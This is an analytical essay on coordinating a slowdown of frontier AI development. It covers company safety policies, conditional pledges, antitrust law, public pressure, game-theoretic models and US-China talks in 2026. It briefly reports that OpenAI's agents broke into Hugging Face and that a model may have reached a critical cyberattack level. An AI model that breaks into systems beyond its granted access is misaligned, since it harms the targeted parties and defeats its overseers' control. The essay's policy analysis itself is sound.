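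Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

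Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company explains that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it made its old promise regardless of what other developers did, which slightly overstates the change. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

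The table sets Anthropic's current clauses beside those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| Company | Condition | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
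| Anthropic | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall safety, and delays as needed to do so |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, within limits |
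| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt some of its own |

Only the second clause is a plain case of "I will if you will". It depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless rival would release Anthropic from it. If all developers adopted the same clause before any had made a strong case for safety, they could all continue development without breaking it.

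The first clause is closer to slowing down alone, for a period that depends on rivals' progress. Neither clause applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, and Amodei's remark that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests this is likely. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so, but that freedom gives rivals little to rely on.

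These clauses also concern safeguards more than speed. In a June essay, Anthropic promised to slow down if others verifiably did so, but it did not add that promise to the policy when it issued version 3.4 a month later. The promise also depended on systems for checking on the others, and those systems did not yet exist.

OpenAI's clause works in the other direction. The company may lower its safeguards only if it judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to stay safer than the other. But it still allows every other developer to lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one.

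Google DeepMind reasons similarly to Anthropic. It wrote in 2025 that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them, so its own adoption might depend on theirs. This may well be true of protection against theft, since securing one company's model helps little if thieves can take an equally dangerous one from another company. The argument is less convincing for precautions against a company losing control of its own model, because those reduce a danger that the company itself creates.

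When every company may relax its commitments because others have, the first to do so has a large effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow. But GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Triggers that do not mention rivals

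Anthropic's old promise was an example of what Holden Karnofsky called an if-then commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer making such a commitment promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure users could not get that help from it.

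A company can test its own models, so it does not need to find out what its competitors are doing. It also does not have to give up anything today. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause because it comes later. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

But a company that reaches the threshold first must stop alone, with all the disadvantages described earlier. An if-then commitment leaves open what rivals will do until the moment when a company has the most to lose by stopping. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, backed the February rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers public goals that a company aspires to meet.

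OpenAI came close to one of its own triggers in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs extra safeguards even during development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which takes about 20% more computing power, and began rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The trigger had some effect, but it also led OpenAI to reconsider the rules just as they became burdensome, although the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update them before reaching that level.

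OpenAI has since moved towards requiring an argument for safety at each stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published in September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

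A common threshold would combine the two kinds of condition. Developers would have to stop when their AI reached a set capability, and applying the rule to all of them would ensure that none stops alone. OpenAI made a proposal of this kind around the start of December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should lie or what would count as passing the check.

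### Who decides whether the condition has been met

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Its own policy shows how hard it is to specify a trigger. The first two clauses in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the rate of AI progress.

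The company changed its wording of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a developer might use AI to do research far faster than before and still not cross the threshold, if other sources of progress slowed enough to offset the gain. That reading is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway progress. But a rival would struggle to tell from outside whether the developer had crossed it.

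The conditions about competitors are even harder to check. Suppose five developers all keep a shared promise, but each must find strong evidence that each of the other four is keeping it. If each search succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty succeed is only 12%. Most of the time, at least one developer would feel entitled to carry on, although nobody had cheated. If one trusted auditor examined all five and published a verdict that everyone accepted, only five judgements would have to succeed, and the chance would rise to 59%. If better evidence raised the success rate of each judgement to 98%, the auditor would confirm all five 90% of the time.

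Companies can also rewrite their promises. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, and it records what has changed. It issued four revisions in the five months after version 3.0. Most were clarifications, and one strengthened outside review, so frequent revision does not by itself show bad faith. But a competitor that had slowed down because of a promise might not learn that it had been withdrawn until the day the change took effect.

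A notice period would reduce this problem. If a company had to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing, its rivals would have time to respond before it gained any lead, which would make leaving the agreement less profitable. This is the reverse of what Fudenberg and Koh call a detection lag, since rivals would learn of the withdrawal before it happened. A contract could require such notice, but contracts between competitors raise legal problems.

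### Antitrust law and the exemption Amodei wants

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, however, without considering the reasons for them, and agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example. A coordinated pause might count as one, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

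Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

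The legal risk depends on how the developers design the pause. In a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk, and a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor falls between the two. The features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

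A public conditional promise can lead to antitrust charges even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on an earnings call that it would end a price war if its rival did, and would resume it otherwise. The Federal Trade Commission charged the company with inviting its rival to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise to pause if others pause has a similar form, although it concerns safety rather than prices. This may be one reason companies phrase such promises as expectations and leave out dates.

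In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. He wrote that governments need only permit the talks, not take part in them (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). ABC News reported that he also hoped the leading developers would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Such limits are much closer to a restriction on output than a conversation is.

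An American waiver would not apply in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin notes that it has since created only one informal safe harbour for standards among competitors, which is limited to sustainability.

Altman also wanted coordination, and that month he told employees that OpenAI might slow down and try to coordinate with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026). But on 14 September he wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence in its safety. His main example was that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to significantly increase capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*.

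He was right about that example, because a company can write safety cases, admit evaluators or slow its own training without making an agreement with a competitor. The law is an obstacle only to a joint limit. Companies therefore can't use it as an excuse for doing nothing, but Altman's remark doesn't show that rivals could lawfully agree on a pace.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and offers its own structure for safety talks. This suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily move on to discussing prices. A narrow exemption could bar discussion of prices and customers and require an outside monitor at every meeting.

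Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, explain when they would accept a safety pause. Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits. His cleanest solution is a law that obliges developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. That would remove the antitrust problem, but developers would again be waiting for Congress to act.

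### A pledge by employees

AI researchers could make a conditional promise even if their employers don't. Under a May 2026 proposal, researchers at the frontier developers would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety research. The proposal was modelled on a moratorium in biology, where scientists agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

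The organisers would first ask researchers what terms they would accept. A website would then list the number of signatures at each company, with the companies' names hidden. Even if the pledge never took effect, the totals would show how many researchers were willing to risk their careers for a slowdown. That would be stronger evidence of concern than signatures on an open letter.

Signing is less safe for an employee than for a firm in the five-firm example. Someone has to check that each signer works at a frontier developer, probably through a work email address, and if the names leaked, signers could lose their jobs before the pledge took effect. Once it did, those who walked out could be fired. Researchers on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal.

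Anonymity protects signers but makes the pledge harder to trust. Nobody could check whether the other signers had stopped work, and a researcher who stayed at the job while others left would gain influence there. Because company names are hidden too, signers couldn't tell whether most signatures came from the more cautious companies. If they did, a walkout would mainly help those companies' competitors, some of which were only two to five months behind by one estimate that spring. A better trigger would require a minimum share of researchers at every company, but then the staff of a single company could block it.

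The pledge also weakens over time, because as AI takes over more of the research, a company can do more without the people who walk out.

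## Public pressure and joint statements

The employees' pledge would put pressure on developers from inside, and voters, journalists, customers and protesters can apply pressure from outside. Pressure can change payoffs by making a developer that races lose staff, customers or political support. It can also change beliefs by making it publicly known that many people, including a developer's rivals, would accept restraint. A large enough change in payoffs works even in a prisoner's dilemma, but a change in beliefs helps only if the developers would stop once they trusted one another to do the same.

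### The price of racing

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and a lone pauser gets 0. Suppose public anger costs any developer that races *s* points. If *p* is again the chance that the rival pauses, racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *s*, and pausing is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 2 − *s*.

If a developer loses 1 point by racing, it must be certain that its rival will pause before pausing itself. If it loses 1.5 points, a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough, and if it loses 2, pausing is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does.

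But the public may blame a developer only if it races while its rival pauses. When both race, each can point out that it is no worse than the other. The required confidence is then 2/(1 + *s*), which is 80% when *s* is 1.5 and 67% when it is 2. This kind of blame never makes it worthwhile to pause when the rival is certain to race. A campaign for a slowdown therefore achieves more by blaming every developer that races than by singling out the worst.

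Companies can use recruitment to put pressure on rivals. Dario Amodei, for example, has recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. The pressure could then disappear once rivals noticed the mistake.

### How one voice brings in others

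The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much a crowd's behavior can depend on one person. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The first person starts a riot alone, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. The two crowds want almost the same things, so counting the people who act is an unreliable way to judge what people want.

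A developer gives up less by speaking in favour of a slowdown than by slowing down, so its threshold for speaking is probably lower. The table gives example thresholds for four developers. Each threshold is the number of other developers that must go first.

| | A | B | C | D | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsing a slowdown** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All four |
| **Slowing down** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Only A |
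| **Slowing down, after pressure on B** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All four |

All four developers can call for a slowdown while only one slows down. In this example, pressure on B does the most good because B could become the second developer to act, while more pressure on A would change nothing.

People must also be able to see what others are willing to do. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explained that public events help groups coordinate by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

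In the first stag hunt table, a developer will pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose A is certain that B is willing to pause if A does, but knows that B sees only a 60% chance that A will pause. B will race, so A will race too, because pausing alone is its worst outcome. A's private knowledge of B's willingness doesn't prevent this, but a public exchange that each can see the other hear could help both.

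Talk may still fail to persuade a rival. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a player may want the other to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. In the stag hunt table, a developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it would announce a pause anyway. Its rival therefore has reason to ignore the announcement. Unenforced pledges did help the groups in the climate experiments described earlier, but those players could not gain a lead by lying.

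### Commentators who investigate

Journalists and other commentators can make talk more reliable by checking it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds them to the earlier model of users, developers and regulators. A commentator can either pay to investigate a developer and advise users correctly, or save the money and guess. Users who follow the advice adopt only products the commentator calls safe.

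A developer again earns 4 from adoption, pays 0.5 to build safely and risks a fine of 1.5. The next table gives its payoffs if all users follow the advice and a guess is wrong half the time.

| | Commentator investigates | Commentator guesses, regulator enforces | Commentator guesses, regulator is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |

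When commentators investigate, safety is the better choice for developers even without a regulator. With lenient regulators, safety is the better choice as long as more than one in eight commentators investigate.

Commentators have their own incentives, however. Let *y* be the share of users who follow their advice and *e* the chance that a guess is wrong. A commentator gains *b* in reputation for correct advice, loses *l* for wrong advice and pays *c* to investigate. Investigating is worthwhile when

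*ye*(*b* + *l*) > *c*.

When *e* is one half, *l* is 1 and everyone follows the advice, any positive reward is enough if an investigation costs 0.5, but the reward must exceed 9 if the investigation costs 5. At that higher cost, the reward must exceed 19 if only half the users follow the advice. Balabanova and colleagues find that when commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

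In a second version of the model, commentators investigate regulators instead of developers. They report the regulators' record to users, who the earlier model assumed could see it for themselves. This version therefore has the same weakness as the earlier model, because regulators stop enforcing the rules when enforcement is expensive. Investigating developers directly avoids that problem, but regulators then have little to do when developers are safe, so they stop checking. If the commentators later lose interest, nobody is watching the developers.

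The paper also has GPT-4o and Mistral Large play all four roles for a single round. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and the developers they could investigate mostly built safely. Like the earlier simulations, this is weak evidence about how people would behave.

The model applies better to dangerous products than to companies developing AI dangerously fast. Customers may abandon an unsafe chatbot, but many of them want the next one sooner. Outsiders also have difficulty investigating a frontier developer, because the most important facts concern AI models the company has not released. Employees already know those facts, which is one reason their warnings attract so much attention, but speaking out may end their careers.

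### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's essay

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year, but no leading developer paused.

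Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea had made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has a point about what researchers could have studied, but a developer that accepts this argument will not want to slow down until its models are close to dangerous. By then, little time may be left to build the tools that a joint slowdown needs.

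In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London protesters wanted Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would halt its frontier models if the other major developers did the same, but the strikes ended without that promise. It would have required nothing of DeepMind until its rivals agreed, and it would have given those rivals one less reason to wait.

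Four months later at Davos, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a universal pause. That was close to what the protesters had wanted, but he did not promise to join a pause. There is no evidence that the strike influenced his answer.

Anthropic went further in its essay of 4 June 2026, arguing that people should be able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work if safety research and institutions fell behind. It promised to study and help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need, and to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies and publish the results. It wrote only that it expected to slow down itself, and only if those systems existed and depending on what its rivals did.

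In its essay, Anthropic described verification as the main obstacle. It pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. Public pressure cannot replace verification, but it can give companies and governments a reason to work on it.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement, appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day, Nolan reported, and eventually 1,386. Its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

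They asked only that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They neither promised to stop work nor asked any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave almost exactly Chwe's reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. He also wanted developers to start designing them voluntarily, before the government became involved.

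Publishing many names together also helps with Granovetter's problem. If a thousand people would each sign only alongside 500 others, nobody will sign first, but an organiser can collect the names privately and publish them all at once.

The statement therefore showed publicly that people at competing companies, some of them very senior, thought a slowdown might become necessary. Each company's managers could no longer assume that only their own staff were worried. But the signatories had agreed only that the option to slow down was needed, not on when to use it, so a developer deciding whether to pause would have learned little about whether its rivals would do the same.

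### Nine hours in September

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned about the threat AI poses to humanity. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and legislators were pressing Mike Johnson, the House speaker, to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. Then, over nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

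Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward".

The next table separates what each party promised from what it wanted others to do.

| Who | Promised without conditions | Asked for or made conditional |
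|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, June** | To study and help build systems for verifying a slowdown, and to hold discussions | Expects to slow or pause if such systems exist and others near the frontier verifiably do so |
| **1,386 employees, July** | Nothing | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| **Amodei, September** | To give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Shared standards and limits among developers in democracies, with government help, and coordination with authoritarian states |
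| **Musk, September** | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| **Altman, September** | To admit evaluators too, and not to sell shares to the public in 2026 | Welcomed federal standards, but said OpenAI need not wait for them before working on safety |
| **Hassabis, September** | Nothing | Said the details "need working through" |

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If that lead is only a few months, his proposal would allow a slowdown of a few months at most.

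The order of events looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, with each executive waiting for someone else to go first. Musk's endorsement was the most surprising because, according to Berkowitz, he had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown (though he had signed the 2023 letter). But all four had also seen the same incidents, resignation and change of mood in Congress, so some might have spoken that week even if the others had not.

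Endorsements this easy to make are also weak evidence of what a company will do. Suppose 90% of executives who would really slow down endorse the idea, and so do 70% of those who would not. A rival that was 50% confident that an executive would slow down should be only 56% confident after seeing the endorsement.

### What the companies did next

That evening, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". The White House soon made waiting for the government even less promising. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

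By early December, Anthropic had partly met the challenge with its training delay and its 14-day wait. Lotz reported that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. OpenAI had begun admitting evaluators on narrower terms, but it had paused only after failures of its own controls. The short endorsements by Musk and Hassabis contained nothing anyone could check.

The companies' model releases are less encouraging. Over the summer, the US government held models back more than any public statement did. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities to be similar. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two months after the leaders of both companies had called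 for a slower pace.

Spending had not visibly slowed either. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026. But companies commit to data centres years in advance, so a change of plan would take time to affect this figure.

None of this contradicts what the executives said on 12 September, because they named no rate of progress, limit on computing power or gap between releases. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's work with evaluators followed from specific promises or policies. By December, general agreement that frontier AI development needed pacing had not led to a common limit.

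### Publicity, incumbents and the reply

Some critics think the calls for restraint served the companies' own plans. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June essay. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

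The share offerings are ambiguous evidence of whether the warnings were publicity. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet also advertises how powerful the product is. But OpenAI gave up its offering for the year, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to promote it. Anthropic disclosed its training delay after its shares had started trading, too late to affect the sale.

The charge of protecting incumbents has more force, since a slowdown that applies equally to everyone leaves the leader in front. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing AI's self-improvement, suggested a rule to prevent this in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, which is wrong because a competitor could use the model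 to build a better one. But the rule does separate a leader's wish for safety from its wish to stay ahead. Anthropic has not offered anything like it, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Amodei answers such doubts by listing what Anthropic has given up. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Turning away customers costs revenue but doesn't slow development. Holding back a finished model is closer to pacing, although a company can still use it internally, where it may speed up research.

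Even an insincere statement can be useful if it is specific. Once a company has promised access for evaluators or a six-week delay, its recruits, its critics and members of Congress can check whether it has kept its word and punish it if it has not. If Musk only says that he agrees with Amodei, he has made no commitment that they can check.

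## Why governments wait for other governments, and what treaties could change

If Congress passed a binding limit on the pace of AI development, each American developer could slow down knowing that its American rivals had to do the same. The September statements gave developers no such assurance. Developers also wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate the slowdown. But the law would not bind developers in China, so legislators would have to decide, as developers do now, whether to slow down without knowing that a rival would do the same.

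The problem is easier between states than between companies in one respect, because fewer parties have to agree. Most developers at or near the frontier are in the United States or China, and each government can bind all the developers in its country. Enforcement is harder, because no higher authority can punish a state for breaking a treaty as a government can fine a company for breaking a law. The state faces only the consequences other states choose to impose. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, so a rival's lead alarms them more than a competitor's larger market share alarms a company.

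### Two accounts of the race between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline speed of development or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and get *A*, while the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. A country at baseline speed has a smaller chance, *x*, against a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, *c*, when AGI arrives. One country's expected payoffs are as follows.

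| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Accelerating improves a country's odds of being first, and that improvement is worth

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline speed gains *g* and loses *c*. If its rival accelerates, the country still gains *g* by accelerating but loses nothing more, because both countries will lose *c* anyway. Joint acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium. If *g* is larger than *c*, joint acceleration is the only equilibrium, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller, joint restraint is also an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt.

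Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that *g* is 12. If the shared cost *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If the cost is higher than 12, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival has at least a *g*/*c* chance of doing the same. That threshold is 80% when the cost is 15 and 20% when it is 60.

In RAND's model, the two countries lose nothing by holding back together, because AGI arrives anyway and is worth just as much. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model give up growth when they slow down together, and they have no shared interest in doing so when risk is low. A government that expects AI to cure diseases or pay off its debts will also see delay as a loss, so RAND's model probably overstates the two countries' shared interest in restraint.

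Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. Suppose each country threatens to accelerate for good after a breach, and ignore any profits they make before AGI. If the chance of AGI is *a* per round and a breach takes *k* rounds to come to light, restraint holds when

*c* > [1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*]*g*.

A shared cost of 5 is far too low for restraint in the one-round game. Over repeated rounds, governments can sustain restraint at that cost even if detecting cheating takes up to five rounds, provided AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 30%, detection can take only one round. So the sooner governments expect AGI, the faster they need to be able to detect cheating.

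Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Their model does not quite show this, because both countries in it already know and agree on every payoff. They list differing perceptions and payoffs among the model's limits. For example, they cite evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about deploying them widely. If China gained only half as much as the United States from being first instead of second, its *g* would be 6. At a shared cost of 10, the United States would then race regardless of what China did, and China would race only because the United States did.

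The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more hopeful. Their paper *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model this is true only if both governments put the shared cost above the gain from speed, or if each would soon see a breach and respond to it. Even then, a state should hold back only if it expects its rival to. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that limits on frontier development can be designed so that governments can verify them and independent auditors can check them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the danger is, which Abraham and colleagues leave open, and how visible cheating would be.

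How close the race is also matters. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries would get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance of power. In the 2013 race model, however, evenly matched teams took the fewest precautions. Both claims can be true, because a truce and a secret head start are both most valuable when the race is close.

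In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong also call the competition between the two countries a stag hunt, but they see the benefit of cooperating as partly avoiding mistakes, such as one side overestimating a threat and escalating. Neither country has to slow down to do that, and their governments have been discussing something close to it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

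In September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). His officials nevertheless proposed talks with China that month. Before President Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

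The U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase in American texts does not necessarily refer to machines that surpass people.

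The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain anyone's AI development or comes with verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental conflict. Two days before the leaders met again in November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

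Bessent wanted somewhat more from the dialogue, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that when Trump agreed to the channel, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

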